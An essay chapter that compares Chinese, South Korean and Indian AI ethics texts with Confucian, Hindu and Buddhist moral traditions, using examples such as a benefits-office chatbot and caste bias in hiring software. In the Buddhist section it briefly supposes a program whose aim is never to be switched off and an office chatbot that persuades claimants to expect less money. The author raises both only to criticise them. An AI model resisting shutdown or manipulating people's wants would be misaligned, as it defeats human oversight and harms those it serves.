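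Three kinds of project need a second review by government-appointed experts: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, systems able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. A project can skip the second review if it already needs a registration or licence that covers ethics. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, written for European standards bodies, notes that the measures contain no penalties of their own. Officials have to punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research.

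A firm developing a flagging program for a Chinese benefits office would probably need the first review but not the second. If its committee refused the project, the firm would have three working days to appeal. A claimant whose payment stopped would have no similar right to appeal under these measures and could only report violations through a general channel.

The drafters improved protection for individuals during the consultation. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), the August 2025 draft listed five things for committees to examine, without including privacy. The final version lists six, adding privacy and moving human well-being to the front. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the ministry began trying out the system in selected provinces in May 2026, citing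 discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as growing risks.

The other two texts of 2026 are voluntary. China's cybersecurity standards committee describes its Ethics-Safety Guidelines as a "principle-based and reference technical document", according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The international action plan of 17 July calls on countries to manage ethical risks throughout an AI system's life, in light of their own conditions. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the plan's drafters worked within the framework of two United Nations texts, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact.

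### Four explanations of the Chinese texts

Fung and Etienne favour Confucian heritage as the explanation. Principles such as "harmony and friendliness" and "shared responsibilities" give them some support, but the vocabulary could have other sources. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (2020), Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Beijing academy, listed "Harmonious AI" among visions of AI that range from human-centred to "Ecology/Cosmos Centric". A cosmos-centred harmony owes at least as much to Daoism as to Confucianism.

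The Communist Party also uses the word "harmony" for its own purposes. Its twelve "core socialist values", announced in 2012, include harmony, justice and friendliness, so the first two of the eight principles could come from that list. Both 2019 texts also call for a community of common destiny for humanity, a phrase central to Xi Jinping's foreign policy. The 2026 measures provide the best documentary evidence that Party doctrine is a source. Their first article cites the 2022 opinions on science ethics as a basis. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued those opinions jointly, with Xi Jinping Thought as their guide. None of the texts contains a comparable reference to the *Analects*. Commentary on the measures can differ from their wording, however. CSET's introduction to the draft refers to protecting the "Communist Party-led social order", while the article itself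 says "public order".

These two explanations are hard to separate because Xi has called since 2021 for combining Marxism with China's traditional culture. A drafter in Beijing may therefore use "harmony" in both senses at once.

The aims of development and security explain more of the detail. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, reproduced in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), gives them equal weight. The 2026 measures also pair them. They name the healthy development of the industry as a purpose and promise small firms help with ethics reviews. They also put systems that could mobilise the public on the short list for a second review. On the day the ethics action plan appeared, other departments issued a broader plan that covered ethics as one of eight areas, alongside data, computing power and industry, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development*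 (2026).

The review borrows its form from medical research, where committees approve projects in advance, and the 2023 measures also cover human participants and laboratory animals. Geopolitechs finds the criteria for AI broadly aligned with those of the OECD and the European Union. One criterion is whether a project's risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits, a test familiar to Western research committees.

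The evidence suggests that Confucian heritage partly explains the wording but had little influence on the binding rules. If Confucian ethics had shaped those rules, one would expect them to assign duties to particular roles or require officials to go first. The committees come closest to the role of remonstrator, since they must tell their own employer when a project is wrong. The measures require employers to let the committees work independently, but employers also fund them and provide their offices.

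### The Confucian case for and against state practice

Official and sympathetic writers describe the Chinese state as a responsible elder. Fung and Etienne compare the state's access to personal data with that of Chinese parents, who routinely see their children's information to guide and protect them. Fung and Etienne defend controls on disinformation in similar terms, arguing that a Confucian government earns its legitimacy through wisdom and merit, and that false reports spread discord. They also cite survey research by Doh Chull Shin, who found that most people in East Asian countries with a Confucian tradition put economic well-being ahead of freedom.

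The classical texts contain strong arguments on the other side. According to the *Zuo Commentary*, an official urged Zichan, the chief minister of Zheng, to destroy the village schools because people gathered there to criticise the government. Zichan refused, saying that he could learn from the criticism, and Confucius is supposed to have cited this as proof of Zichan's humaneness. In December 2019 the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new disease, and the police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. The authorities withdrew the reprimand after he died of the disease. By the standard of the *Zuo Commentary*, Li was doing a subject's duty and the police were wrong to stop him. In the 2000s, when the government was promoting a "harmonious society", Chinese internet users made a related point when they began to say that censors had "harmonised" a deleted post.

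The comparison with parents also implies that a state claiming a parent's access must accept objections from its citizens, because the *Classic of Filial Piety* holds that a son must argue with a father who is about to do wrong. When a duke praised a man for testifying that his father had stolen a sheep, Confucius replied that in his own village fathers and sons covered for one another. A Confucian can therefore object to surveillance that turns family members into informants, even when the information is true.

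Fung and Etienne are nevertheless right that the early Confucians wanted government for the people, by the most capable. Remonstrance required advisers to speak but did not protect them from a ruler who disliked the advice, and emperors had many such advisers flogged or killed. Joseph Chan offers a remedy in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014). He argues that people should settle their affairs through virtue and mutual concern where they can, but need rights to fall back on when a relationship breaks down. A Confucian drafter can therefore include a right of appeal without abandoning the theory. The flagged claimant should first be able to talk to an official who knows the case, and then go to a tribunal if that fails.

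### South Korea's principles of August 2026

South Korea is a useful test of whether Confucian heritage explains a country's AI principles. The Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910, made Confucianism the state doctrine and maintained offices whose officials were responsible for criticising the king. If heritage shapes AI principles, Confucian influence should be at least as clear in South Korea's principles as in China's.

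South Korea's science ministry announced national AI ethics principles on 24 August 2026. Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, lists their three core values as human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. The seven principles under these values are human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The ministry explains dignity as respecting people as ends in themselves and not as means, which is Kant's formula of humanity almost word for word. The country's constitution also guarantees human worth and dignity, which gave the drafters a more immediate source for that value than Kant or Confucius.

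The common good, which the ministry describes as social trust and collective interests beyond individual benefit, would suit a Confucian, an Aristotelian or a Catholic equally well. Human-centredness is the best match for Confucian ethics, because it means that AI should support people's judgement without replacing it and that people should not rely on AI too much. Wong could fully endorse that principle, but so could the European experts who wrote the requirement on human agency and oversight. The published values and principles do not mention roles, ritual, self-cultivation or harmony, and nothing in them is distinctively Confucian.

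The Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt thinks some Western ethical principles have parallels in Confucian thought, according to *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert* (Shao, 2026), an interview for China's state news agency.

The principles are not binding. Choi Kyoung-jin, director of a centre for AI policy at Gachon University, told Lee that they set out what the government considers important and that nobody faces sanctions for ignoring them. Choi wants industries and companies to write concrete codes for particular services. An unnamed industry official said that developers obviously have to do these things anyway and that the practical impact is small. In an earlier version of the story, *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (2026), Choi warned that treating the principles as detailed rules could make them less useful, because ethical problems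 differ so much between services. The lack of detail is therefore partly deliberate. The government plans to add case-based guidance and checklists for each sector, and existing laws continue to apply.

A Confucian might defend soft guidance of this kind by citing Confucius's warning that punishments teach people only to evade them. But Confucius expected the ruler's own conduct to lead people to behave well where punishments could not. To set that example, the South Korean government would have to apply the seven principles to its own systems first and publish the results.

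## Deriving principles from Hindu ethics and reading India's official texts

Hindu thinkers, like Confucians, attach many duties to roles, but many of them also think people perform a role best when they stop caring what they gain from it. Hinduism has no single founder, creed or book, so a drafter has to choose among sources that often disagree. The most useful are the epic *Mahabharata*, the *Bhagavad Gita*, which is a dialogue within it, and law books such as the *Manusmriti*.

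### Common and particular duties

Hindu writers traditionally name four aims of human life: *dharma* (right conduct), *artha* (wealth and power), *kama* (pleasure) and *moksha* (liberation from the cycle of rebirth). In the *Kamasutra*, Vatsyayana ranks dharma above artha and artha above kama when they conflict, except for kings, who should put artha first because social life depends on it. Under the general rule, a company may seek profit from an AI system as long as it earns the profit rightly, but the exception could allow a minister to put national growth ahead of a safety rule. A drafter who cites the four aims therefore has to say which ranking applies to the state.

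The duties common to everyone (*sadharana-dharma*) are easy to turn into principles. The *Manusmriti* lists non-harm, truthfulness, not stealing, purity and control of the senses. Particular duties (*vishesha-dharma*) vary with occupation, family relationship, stage of life and, in the law books, the class a person is born into. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) gives two examples of how particular duties modify the common ones. A soldier can believe in non-harm and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor can believe in truthfulness and still lie to a patient to prevent shock.

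Hindu sources differ on how much circumstances can change a common duty. In the *Mahabharata*, an ascetic named Kaushika has vowed always to tell the truth, so he tells robbers which way their victims ran. The robbers kill the victims, and Kaushika goes to hell. The *Manusmriti* advises against telling painful truths but also forbids pleasant lies, so under its rule the doctor could keep silent but not deceive. The *Manusmriti*'s stricter rule is the better default for software. A program can rarely verify whom it is talking to, and users who know that it sometimes lies for their good can't rely on its reassurances.

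Suppose someone asks the benefits office's chatbot why Meera Rao's payment has stopped. The right answer depends on who is asking.

| Who asks | What the office owes this person | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rao | An account of its decision | The reason, the evidence and how to appeal |
| The investigator on the case | What the investigation needs | The evidence and the program's estimate of overpayment |
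| Rao's landlord | Honesty, but no information about Rao | A refusal to discuss anyone's claim |

None of these answers is a lie, but telling the landlord that the payment had gone through would be. A utilitarian might recommend the same three answers for their effects. On the Hindu view, the answers follow from the roles, so the landlord gets no answer even when gossip would do no harm. The chatbot also has to verify the asker's role, since anyone can claim to be the investigator.

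These roles don't give officials a reason to favour their relatives. Varshney follows the scholar Arti Dhand, who contrasts Hindu ethics with the feminist ethics of care. Care ethicists give preference to people with whom one has a special relationship, such as one's children, but under the Hindu ideal such preference is selfish.

### Acting without attachment to reward

At the start of the Gita, the warrior Arjuna sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army and refuses to fight, because victory would destroy families on both sides. His charioteer Krishna, a god in human form, replies that fighting a just war is a warrior's duty, and that it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well. Krishna adds that Arjuna has a claim only to the action, not to its fruits. Later writers call this *nishkama karma*, action without desire for reward.

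Krishna can sound like a deontologist who ignores consequences. The economist Amartya Sen took Arjuna's side for that reason, noting that the war in the epic leaves a land full of funeral pyres and grieving women. Krishna's defenders can point to a verse in the last chapter that condemns acting without regard to the consequences or the harm the action will do. On their reading, people should study the results of an action carefully but not act for personal gain.

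A drafter can derive two requirements from this reading. An office must assess likely harms before it launches a system, and the pay of the people who judge the system must not depend on what they find.

India's public health insurance scheme shows how hard it is to separate payment from results. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI* (2021) describes a program that looks for fraudulent hospital claims. A flag never stops a patient's treatment, but the hospital isn't paid until a state anti-fraud unit has investigated. The vendor's pay depends partly on the ratio of correct flags to cases, and it must also find a minimum number and value of frauds. These terms reward accuracy, but a vendor short of the minimum has a motive to flag doubtful claims. The scheme would apply the Gita's teaching if it left the decision on each flag to salaried investigators with no stake in how many frauds are found.

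Krishna also tells Arjuna to act for the sake of *lokasamgraha*, usually translated as the welfare of the world but literally "holding the world together". He says that other people copy whatever the best people do, so the wise should work as hard as the ignorant, but without their attachment. The philosopher Shankara, writing around the eighth century, took the term to mean keeping people from going astray. Modern readers such as Bal Gangadhar Tilak and Gandhi understood it as service to society. Like the Confucian idea of rule by example, *lokasamgraha* supports running automated checks on senior officials too. It can also count against a system that raises total well-being but sets groups against one another. But rulers can defend almost any existing order as the one that holds the world together.

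### One morality for every language model

Varshney, an IBM researcher, applies particular duty to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Companies align these models, which means training them to behave according to chosen values. Varshney argues that imposing one morality on every user repeats a colonial pattern. Scholars call domination that outlasts formal colonial rule "coloniality", and they include domination over what counts as knowledge. In Varshney's account, colonisers presented Western philosophy as rational and secular and dismissed Hindu moral philosophy as irrational.

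Varshney finds the same pattern in three features of current practice. Companies sell access to closed models, so the communities that use a model can't change its values. The companies also assume that those values are universal, and they write them as explicit commands, although Hindus have taught morality largely through stories, painting and dance. Varshney questions even words such as "harmless", asking, "Harmless to whom?" Varshney proposes letting communities adapt open models to their own values, and argues that Hindu thought justifies this because particular duties allow right and wrong to depend on context.

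The argument combines an objection to who decides with a claim that values are not universal, and the objection is more convincing. These are separate issues, since a company could impose a highly contextual morality on users who never agreed to it, and a community could freely adopt a universal one. Universal principles also permit different outputs in different contexts. In the chatbot example, a utilitarian could approve all three answers.

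Denying that values are universal also weakens Varshney's own case. If imposing values on others is wrong only by the standards of some communities, a company from another community has no reason to stop. Varshney calls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights subject to coloniality, and objects that Anthropic drew on it for the principles used to train its Claude models. But people from colonised countries helped write the Declaration. Hansa Mehta, the Indian delegate, persuaded the drafters to replace "all men" with "all human beings" in the first article.

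Some norms should not vary by community. For example, India's policy document *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh et al., 2025) warns that people could misuse AI models for medical scans to learn the sex of a foetus. Indian law bans such tests because some families abort girls. A community with a strong preference for sons might want a model that reveals the sex, and Varshney's proposal would let it ask for one.

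Varshney can reply that the common duty of non-harm still applies. But Varshney also allows for good behaviour that has "nothing to do with" the common duties, and describes arguments for tighter controls as paternalistic. Varshney answers the worry that loosely controlled models are dangerous by citing an estimate that they add negligible risk. That estimate concerned the models of 2023, and more capable models need a new estimate.

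Someone also has to speak for the community. Varshney acknowledges that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify vigilantism and legislation against Muslims, and rejects this as a perversion of both Hinduism and decolonial theory. A drafter can guard against such misuse by letting communities make the common duties more specific but not weaker, and by letting any member use the unadapted model instead. A temple trust could then adapt a model's advice on ritual, but a landlords' association could not adapt a model to help its members turn away Muslim tenants.

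### The caste objection

Duties that depend on a person's station have long supported caste. The *Manusmriti* assigns Brahmins to teach, Kshatriyas to govern, Vaishyas to trade and farm, and Shudras to serve the other three classes. People outside these four classes, many of whose descendants now call themselves Dalits, fared worst.

In the *Mahabharata*, a tribal youth named Ekalavya asks the royal instructor Drona to teach him archery, and Drona refuses. Ekalavya practises in front of a statue of Drona until he is the best archer in the world. Drona then demands his right thumb as a teacher's fee, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Varshney draws the lesson that open models don't help communities that can't afford to run them. The story is also evidence for the caste objection, because Ekalavya loses his skill by fulfilling a pupil's duty to his teacher.

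B. R. Ambedkar, a Dalit jurist who later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, led a public burning of the *Manusmriti* in 1927. In *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), he argued that caste divides labourers as well as labour, and that reform would fail as long as Hindus held sacred the scriptures that supported caste. He also read the Gita as a philosophical defence of the four classes.

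Hindu reformers such as Dayananda Saraswati, who founded the Arya Samaj movement in 1875, replied that character and work, not birth, determine a person's class. The texts offer some support for this view. Krishna says he created the four classes according to people's qualities and actions, and a king in the *Mahabharata* says that a truthful and generous Shudra is no Shudra. Ambedkar answered that if merit decides a person's place, there is no need to keep the old labels, which everyone associates with birth.

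Varshney cites scholars who say that the rigid caste system is a colonial construction. British officials did harden caste categories, partly through the census, but the *Manusmriti* was already about fifteen centuries old when the British took Bengal.

A more promising reply starts from the common duties. If everyone owes non-harm and compassion to everyone else, a role that requires its holder to degrade other people cannot create a genuine duty. This conclusion does not appear in the old law books, which list common duties and class duties side by side. Anyone who relies on the reply is therefore reforming the tradition and should acknowledge that.

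A drafter of principles for AI systems can limit particular duty to roles that people take on and can leave, such as investigator or nurse, and exclude any status that comes from birth. This stops a system from treating caste as a role, but discrimination can still enter indirectly. For example, a recruitment program might never see applicants' caste but still see their surname, village and school. If it shortlists 50 of 100 qualified Dalit applicants and 280 of 400 other qualified applicants, the selection rates are 50 percent and 70 percent. Deleting surnames may not close the gap, because a village can also reveal caste.

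To find the gap, the employer has to know the caste of at least a sample of applicants, who should disclose it voluntarily. The European safeguards for using sensitive data to correct bias would suit this purpose too. Indian law reserves some public jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes and tribes. A fairness rule that only required ignoring caste would therefore forbid both the audit and the reserved places. The rule should instead forbid using caste to exclude people, require employers to measure the gap, and permit any affirmative action the law provides.

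Existing law may not be enough to address discriminatory hiring software. Ravindran and colleagues list the 1989 law against atrocities towards disadvantaged castes and tribes among those that could apply. But it punishes specified offences, and an unintended gap of 20 percentage points would be hard to prosecute under it.

### The greater good and the Constitution

NITI Aayog wrote in India's 2018 strategy that AI should serve "the greater good", and that India should pursue the "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth". A Hindu could find *lokasamgraha* in these phrases, as Chacko found *dharma* in the strategy's treatment of privacy, but a follower of Bentham could also have written them. NITI Aayog itself argues on economic grounds that the government should lead where AI has the largest externalities (effects on people other than the buyer and seller).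 In farming, for example, private firms acting alone may not find the investment worthwhile.

The strategy's ethics chapter covers fairness, transparency, privacy and security. NITI Aayog observed that most discussions of AI ethics derive from a framework of fairness, accountability and transparency, which computer scientists had already popularized. It suggested that developers should be liable only when their negligence causes harm, and that nobody should be able to sue over a harm that is only feared. These proposals protect developers who test their products, but they leave some injured people without compensation.

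In 2021 NITI Aayog derived its principles from India's constitution and laws. It placed constitutional morality above social morality, so that minorities keep their rights even when most people disapprove of them. It credited this idea to Supreme Court cases "such as Naz Foundation and Navtej Johar", both of which concerned the criminalisation of gay sex. In fact, the Delhi High Court decided *Naz Foundation* in 2009. The Supreme Court reversed it in 2013, then struck down the ban on consensual gay sex in *Navtej Johar* in 2018.

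Ambedkar introduced the phrase "constitutional morality" into the debates on India's constitution, telling the Constituent Assembly in 1948 that it was not a natural sentiment and that Indians had yet to learn it. India's AI principles therefore rest on an idea that he and later judges used to restrain inherited custom, which is almost the opposite of deriving them from Hindu heritage.

NITI Aayog listed the relevant parts of the constitution and then seven principles, but did not match them one by one. The closest matches are as follows.

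| Constitutional source | What it protects | Closest AI principle |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Equality before the law | Equality |
| Articles 15 and 16 | Freedom from discrimination, with room for affirmative action | Inclusivity and non-discrimination |
| Article 21 | Life, including health care and privacy | Safety and reliability; privacy and security |
| Article 38 | Economic welfare and smaller inequalities | Inclusivity and non-discrimination |
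| Court rulings on decision-making and state action | Openness and accountability | Transparency; accountability |

Six of the principles would fit into almost any international list, and NITI Aayog had help from abroad. The World Economic Forum was its "knowledge partner", and Microsoft helped it obtain legal advice. The constitution's influence is clearest in the third principle, on inclusivity and non-discrimination, which names religion, race, caste, sex, descent, and place of birth or residence, all grounds found in Articles 15 and 16. In its *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document*, the Centre for Internet and Society also read the 2020 draft as an attempt to meet constitutional responsibilities. A surprising omission is Article 17, which abolishes untouchability and binds private citizens as well as the state.

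The seventh principle, which has no match in the table, is that AI should encourage good human values and never upset "social harmony" within or between communities. If an audit program finds that a rural bank refuses loans to Dalits, publishing the result will disturb harmony in the village, so an official could cite this principle to suppress it. Constitutional morality requires publishing it. A drafter could remove the conflict by adding that exposing unlawful discrimination never counts as disturbing harmony.

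### Seven sutras

India's electronics ministry released its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. Their seven principles are called *sutras*, the term for the terse statements that make up Sanskrit treatises. They are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Ravindran and colleagues, the drafting committee, adapted them from sutras that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had written for the financial sector that August. They explain the sutras in terms of trust, inclusion and national development, not dharma.

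The third sutra is the most distinctive. Ravindran and colleagues write that "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this is a tie-breaker. If launching a system and waiting have the same expected value, the office should launch. If launching is worse, other things are not equal and the sutra does not apply. The committee also wants innovation to "maximise overall benefit while reducing potential harm", which is close to the utilitarian formula. But its goals for innovation include global competitiveness, which is not a utilitarian aim in itself.

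A government summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), repeats the sutra's full sentence in its main text. But its opening list of key takeaways strengthens the sutra by leaving out the condition and saying only that the guidelines prioritise innovation over restraint. In the second sutra, the committee wanted AI to reflect the values of the people it serves. The summary instead refers to "societal values", which is closer to the social morality that NITI Aayog had ranked below the constitution.

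The committee's instructions explain "Innovation over Restraint" better than the Gita does. A commentator could trace the principle to the Gita, because Krishna also warns Arjuna against attachment to inaction, but the duty of non-harm would have explained "Restraint over Innovation" just as well. The government asked the committee for a framework that would promote innovation and adoption while mitigating risks, and for guidelines that would make Indian firms more competitive. The committee concluded that India does not need a separate AI law for now and advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary.

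### The New Delhi summit

Participants in the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi that February, opened their declaration with the phrase *sarvajan hitaya, sarvajan sukhaya*, which they translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, names the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom among its adopters. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91. The principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The declaration's seven pillars, called "Chakras", or wheels, cover ordinary policy subjects such as access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills.

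The opening phrase is Sanskrit but not specifically Hindu. It closely follows a line in the Buddhist scriptures in which the Buddha sends out his first monks for the welfare and happiness of the many. The Bahujan Samaj Party, which draws much of its support from Dalits, used the version with "all" as a slogan in Uttar Pradesh in the 2000s.

The phrase could still support a demanding principle. Gandhi rejected the greatest good of the greatest number and called for the good of all, so a policy that benefits 90 people at the expense of 10 would fail his standard. The declaration's opening sentence is weaker because it calls for humanity to share the benefits of AI but doesn't mention who bears the losses.

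### Sanskrit words and Hindu reasons

India's religious diversity and secular constitution make it unlikely that officials would base AI principles on Hindu doctrine. In the 2011 census, about 80 percent of Indians were Hindu and 14 percent Muslim, and most of the rest were Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists or Jains. The constitution's preamble has described the republic as secular since 1976, and the Supreme Court treats secularism as part of the constitution's basic structure, which Parliament cannot remove by amendment. The court's motto is a Sanskrit phrase associated with the *Mahabharata*, "Where there is dharma, there is victory", but Indian institutions often use Sanskrit for mottos, much as European ones use Latin.

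Replacing "sutra" with "principle" and "Chakra" with "pillar" would not change any requirement in the 2025 guidelines or the summit declaration. The reasons given in India's texts mainly concern development in 2018 and 2025 and the constitution in 2021, and many of the values listed are international. On this evidence, some of the wording comes from Hindu ethics, but none of the stated reasons do.

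An Indian drafter who wanted Hindu content would have to add it, for example by making a system's answers depend on role or by separating reviewers' pay from their findings. In a public document, the drafter would also have to justify these requirements with reasons that a Muslim or an atheist could accept, such as protecting privacy for the first and preventing biased reviews for the second.

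## Deriving principles from Buddhist ethics

The Buddha, who taught in northern India around the fifth century BCE, denied that birth decides a person's worth and told Brahmins that people become Brahmins by what they do. Ambedkar converted to Buddhism in 1956 partly for that reason, along with several hundred thousand other Dalits. A drafter who starts from Buddhist ethics can therefore largely avoid the caste objection, but has to work with the teaching that nobody has a permanent self.

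### Suffering, non-self and the precepts

The Buddha's basic teaching, the four noble truths, is that life involves *dukkha* (usually translated as suffering), that craving causes it, that it can end, and that a path of ethical conduct, meditation and wisdom leads to its end. *Dukkha* includes pain and grief, but also the dissatisfaction of people who get what they want and soon want something else.

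Buddhists think craving rests on a mistake about the self. In their view, a person consists of changing physical and mental processes, with no permanent self behind them. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nagasena compares a person to a chariot, which is neither its wheels nor its axle nor anything apart from its parts. Buddhists also hold that a person's processes, like everything else, arise from causes and conditions, a doctrine called dependent origination. An engineer who accepts it will look for the causes of an AI system's wrong decision in the data, the deadline and the managers' targets as well as in the code.

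Lay Buddhists undertake five precepts: not to kill, take what is not given, commit sexual misconduct, lie or use intoxicants. The precepts are training rules that people adopt for themselves, not commands from a god. The Buddha identified *karma*, or morally significant action, with intention, so someone who steps on an ant by accident has not broken the precept against killing.

Theravada is the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka and much of mainland Southeast Asia. Its ideal is the arhat, a person who has ended their own craving. Mahayana Buddhists, most of whom live in East Asia and the Himalayas, admire the bodhisattva, who vows to reach awakening in order to free all beings. Mahayana philosophers also extend the idea of non-self to all things and call this emptiness.

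The Mahayana and Theravada traditions differ most sharply when compassion conflicts with a precept. In a Mahayana scripture, a ship's captain learns that a robber on board plans to murder 500 merchants. The captain, who is the Buddha in an earlier life, kills the robber out of compassion for everyone involved, including the robber, who would otherwise go to hell for the murders. Theravada commentators hold that intentional killing always involves some aversion, so nobody can kill from pure compassion.

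### Virtue, consequences or a way of seeing

Scholars disagree about which Western theory Buddhist ethics resembles. In *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992), Damien Keown compared it to Aristotle's virtue ethics. On this reading, nirvana is the perfection of virtues such as generosity and wisdom, so a good act is part of the goal as well as a means to it.

In *Consequences of Compassion* (2009), Charles Goodman reads Buddhist ethics as consequentialist. He finds something like rule consequentialism in Theravada and something closer to act consequentialism in Mahayana writers, with virtue counted as part of well-being. In *Buddhist Ethics* (2021), Jay Garfield thinks neither label fits. According to Garfield, Buddhists aim to change how people experience the world, so that they stop seeing themselves at its centre and respond to others with care.

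The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* explains that beginners agree to rules that forbid destructive acts, but the role of these rules changes for people at a very high spiritual level.

Suppose a care home buys a companion chatbot for residents with dementia, and the chatbot's principles include "the system shall not deceive". A resident whose husband died years ago keeps asking the chatbot when he will visit.

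| Reading | What happens to the principle | What the home requires |
|---|---|---|
| Keown | It remains firm, because deceiving people damages the character of those who arrange it | The chatbot never says that the husband is coming, and invites the resident to talk about him |
| Goodman | It becomes a strong default that can yield when a lie would reduce suffering overall | The chatbot may say that he is busy today if staff have evidence that this comforts the resident |
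| Garfield | It becomes a principle about how staff see the resident | The chatbot alerts a nurse, and the home checks whether staff now visit less often |

Goodman's reading gives a company less freedom to make exceptions than the table suggests. The Mahayana philosopher Asanga allowed bodhisattvas to break precepts out of compassion, but a company that sells chatbot subscriptions can hardly claim the same permission. A consequentialist drafter who doubts the company's motives will prefer a rule without exceptions, and so reach the same requirement as Keown.

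### Reducing suffering as the test

Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, has developed a Buddhist theory for AI. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises an article in which Hongladarom accepts facial recognition only where someone can show that it reduces suffering. Hongladarom also asks the people who build AI to cultivate their own character, because compassion and accountability depend on it.

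This test is stricter than the utilitarian one. A photo filter that amuses a million people and harms nobody passes a utilitarian test but fails this one, because it reduces almost no suffering. Applied literally, the test would also exclude most games. A drafter should therefore reserve it for systems that can do serious harm, and ask their developers for evidence before launch.

In *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, Hongladarom (2024) argues that existing guidelines lack a theory, so readers can't tell why a given principle is on the list. Hongladarom finds Kant's theory too formal and abstract to suit Asian traditions, and thinks utilitarianism neglects what makes life meaningful. Hongladarom considers virtue ethics closer to what is needed, but says it lacks the account of emptiness and non-self that gives Buddhists a clear programme of self-cultivation. The paper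 proposes a global framework based on the premise that everyone wants to be happy and avoid suffering. The framework could omit Buddhist terms, as many meditation apps do.

The premise could win wide agreement, but only because it leaves out what is distinctive about Buddhism, and even Bentham could have accepted it. Buddhism's distinctive claim is that suffering comes from misunderstanding reality, including the self, and Christians and Muslims who believe in a soul will reject this. Hongladarom replies that all cultures share one material reality. However, they still disagree about what else exists. The claim about Kant and Asia is also too broad, since South Korea's science ministry put Kant's formula of humanity into its AI principles.

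In *Classical Ethics in A/IS* (autonomous and intelligent systems), a committee of IEEE, an international association of engineers, took a more modest position. It recommended adding Buddhist ethics to Western methods because Buddhist ethics leads to principles about relationships instead of absolute ones. The committee gave no sample principle, but one for the benefits office might be "claimants and the official deciding their claim can always reach each other", where a deontologist would write "every claimant has a right to a hearing". A disclaimer states that the recommendations are the committee members' own and not IEEE's.

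The committee underestimated Buddhists when it wrote that they simply assume liberation is good and do not ask where moral reasons come from. Shantideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, addressed the source of moral reasons when he argued that suffering has no owner, so nobody has a special reason to prevent only their own.

### The bodhisattva vow as a design aim

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) proposes building the bodhisattva's commitment into AI systems. It translates *dukkha* as "stress" and defines it as the gap between a system's current and optimal states. It defines care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and pursue that relief.

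They then compare agents by how far their goals can extend in space and time. A bacterium manages the sugar around it, a dog cares about what is nearby and about to happen, and a human can work for a result beyond their own lifetime. Someone who takes the bodhisattva vow promises to help all beings everywhere, so the range of their care becomes infinite, although their abilities stay the same.

Doctor and colleagues conclude that expanding an AI system's care for others would make it more intelligent as well as kinder. They argue that selfish aims are narrow because one individual's needs are limited. Even Mara, the demon who tries to prevent people from awakening, only wants beings to go on suffering, which takes less understanding than helping each of them flourish.

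The argument is weakest at this point, because even if a bodhisattva needs great intelligence, it does not follow that a highly intelligent system will care about anyone. To keep people suffering against their will, Mara would also have to be intelligent enough to anticipate everything they might try. A program with the narrow aim of never being switched off might likewise have to understand a great deal about the people around it.

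Defining suffering as a gap creates another difficulty. If a claimant expects £100 a week and receives £60, the office can close the £40 gap by paying the difference or by using a chatbot to persuade the claimant to expect £60. Buddhists teach people to want less, so they can't dismiss the second method as easily as others can. Their best reply is that giving up craving ends suffering only when people come to understand it for themselves, and that an office which pacifies claimants to save money is acting from greed. A designer who adopts the vow should therefore forbid the system from meeting its target by changing what people want.

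Doctor and colleagues also suggest that what we owe another being depends on how much care it shows or could show. This differs from ordinary Buddhist compassion, which extends to a tick because the tick can suffer, no matter how little it cares about others.

Other researchers have put Buddhist ideas into a model's instructions. A writer in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle doubts that a machine can have compassion, and asks whether *appamada*, vigilance about not doing harm, is instead the responsibility of developers and users.

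### Requirements that most lists leave out

If craving causes suffering, a product that increases craving does harm even when it gives users what they ask for. The Future of Life Institute's *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* applies this idea to the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's time. It treats freedom of attention as the starting point for changing one's habits.

Suppose a video app's new recommender raises average viewing from 40 to 55 minutes a day, and the share of users who say they watched longer than they intended rises from 20 to 45 percent. A preference utilitarian might count the extra wishes the app satisfies as a benefit. A Buddhist would point out that the app created many of those wishes and that they will return tomorrow. A drafter of AI principles can forbid developers to train a recommender to maximise viewing time, and require them to remove features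 such as autoplay if the only measured benefit is longer use. Critics may call this paternalistic, but the drafter can answer most of that criticism by measuring only the use that people themselves regret.

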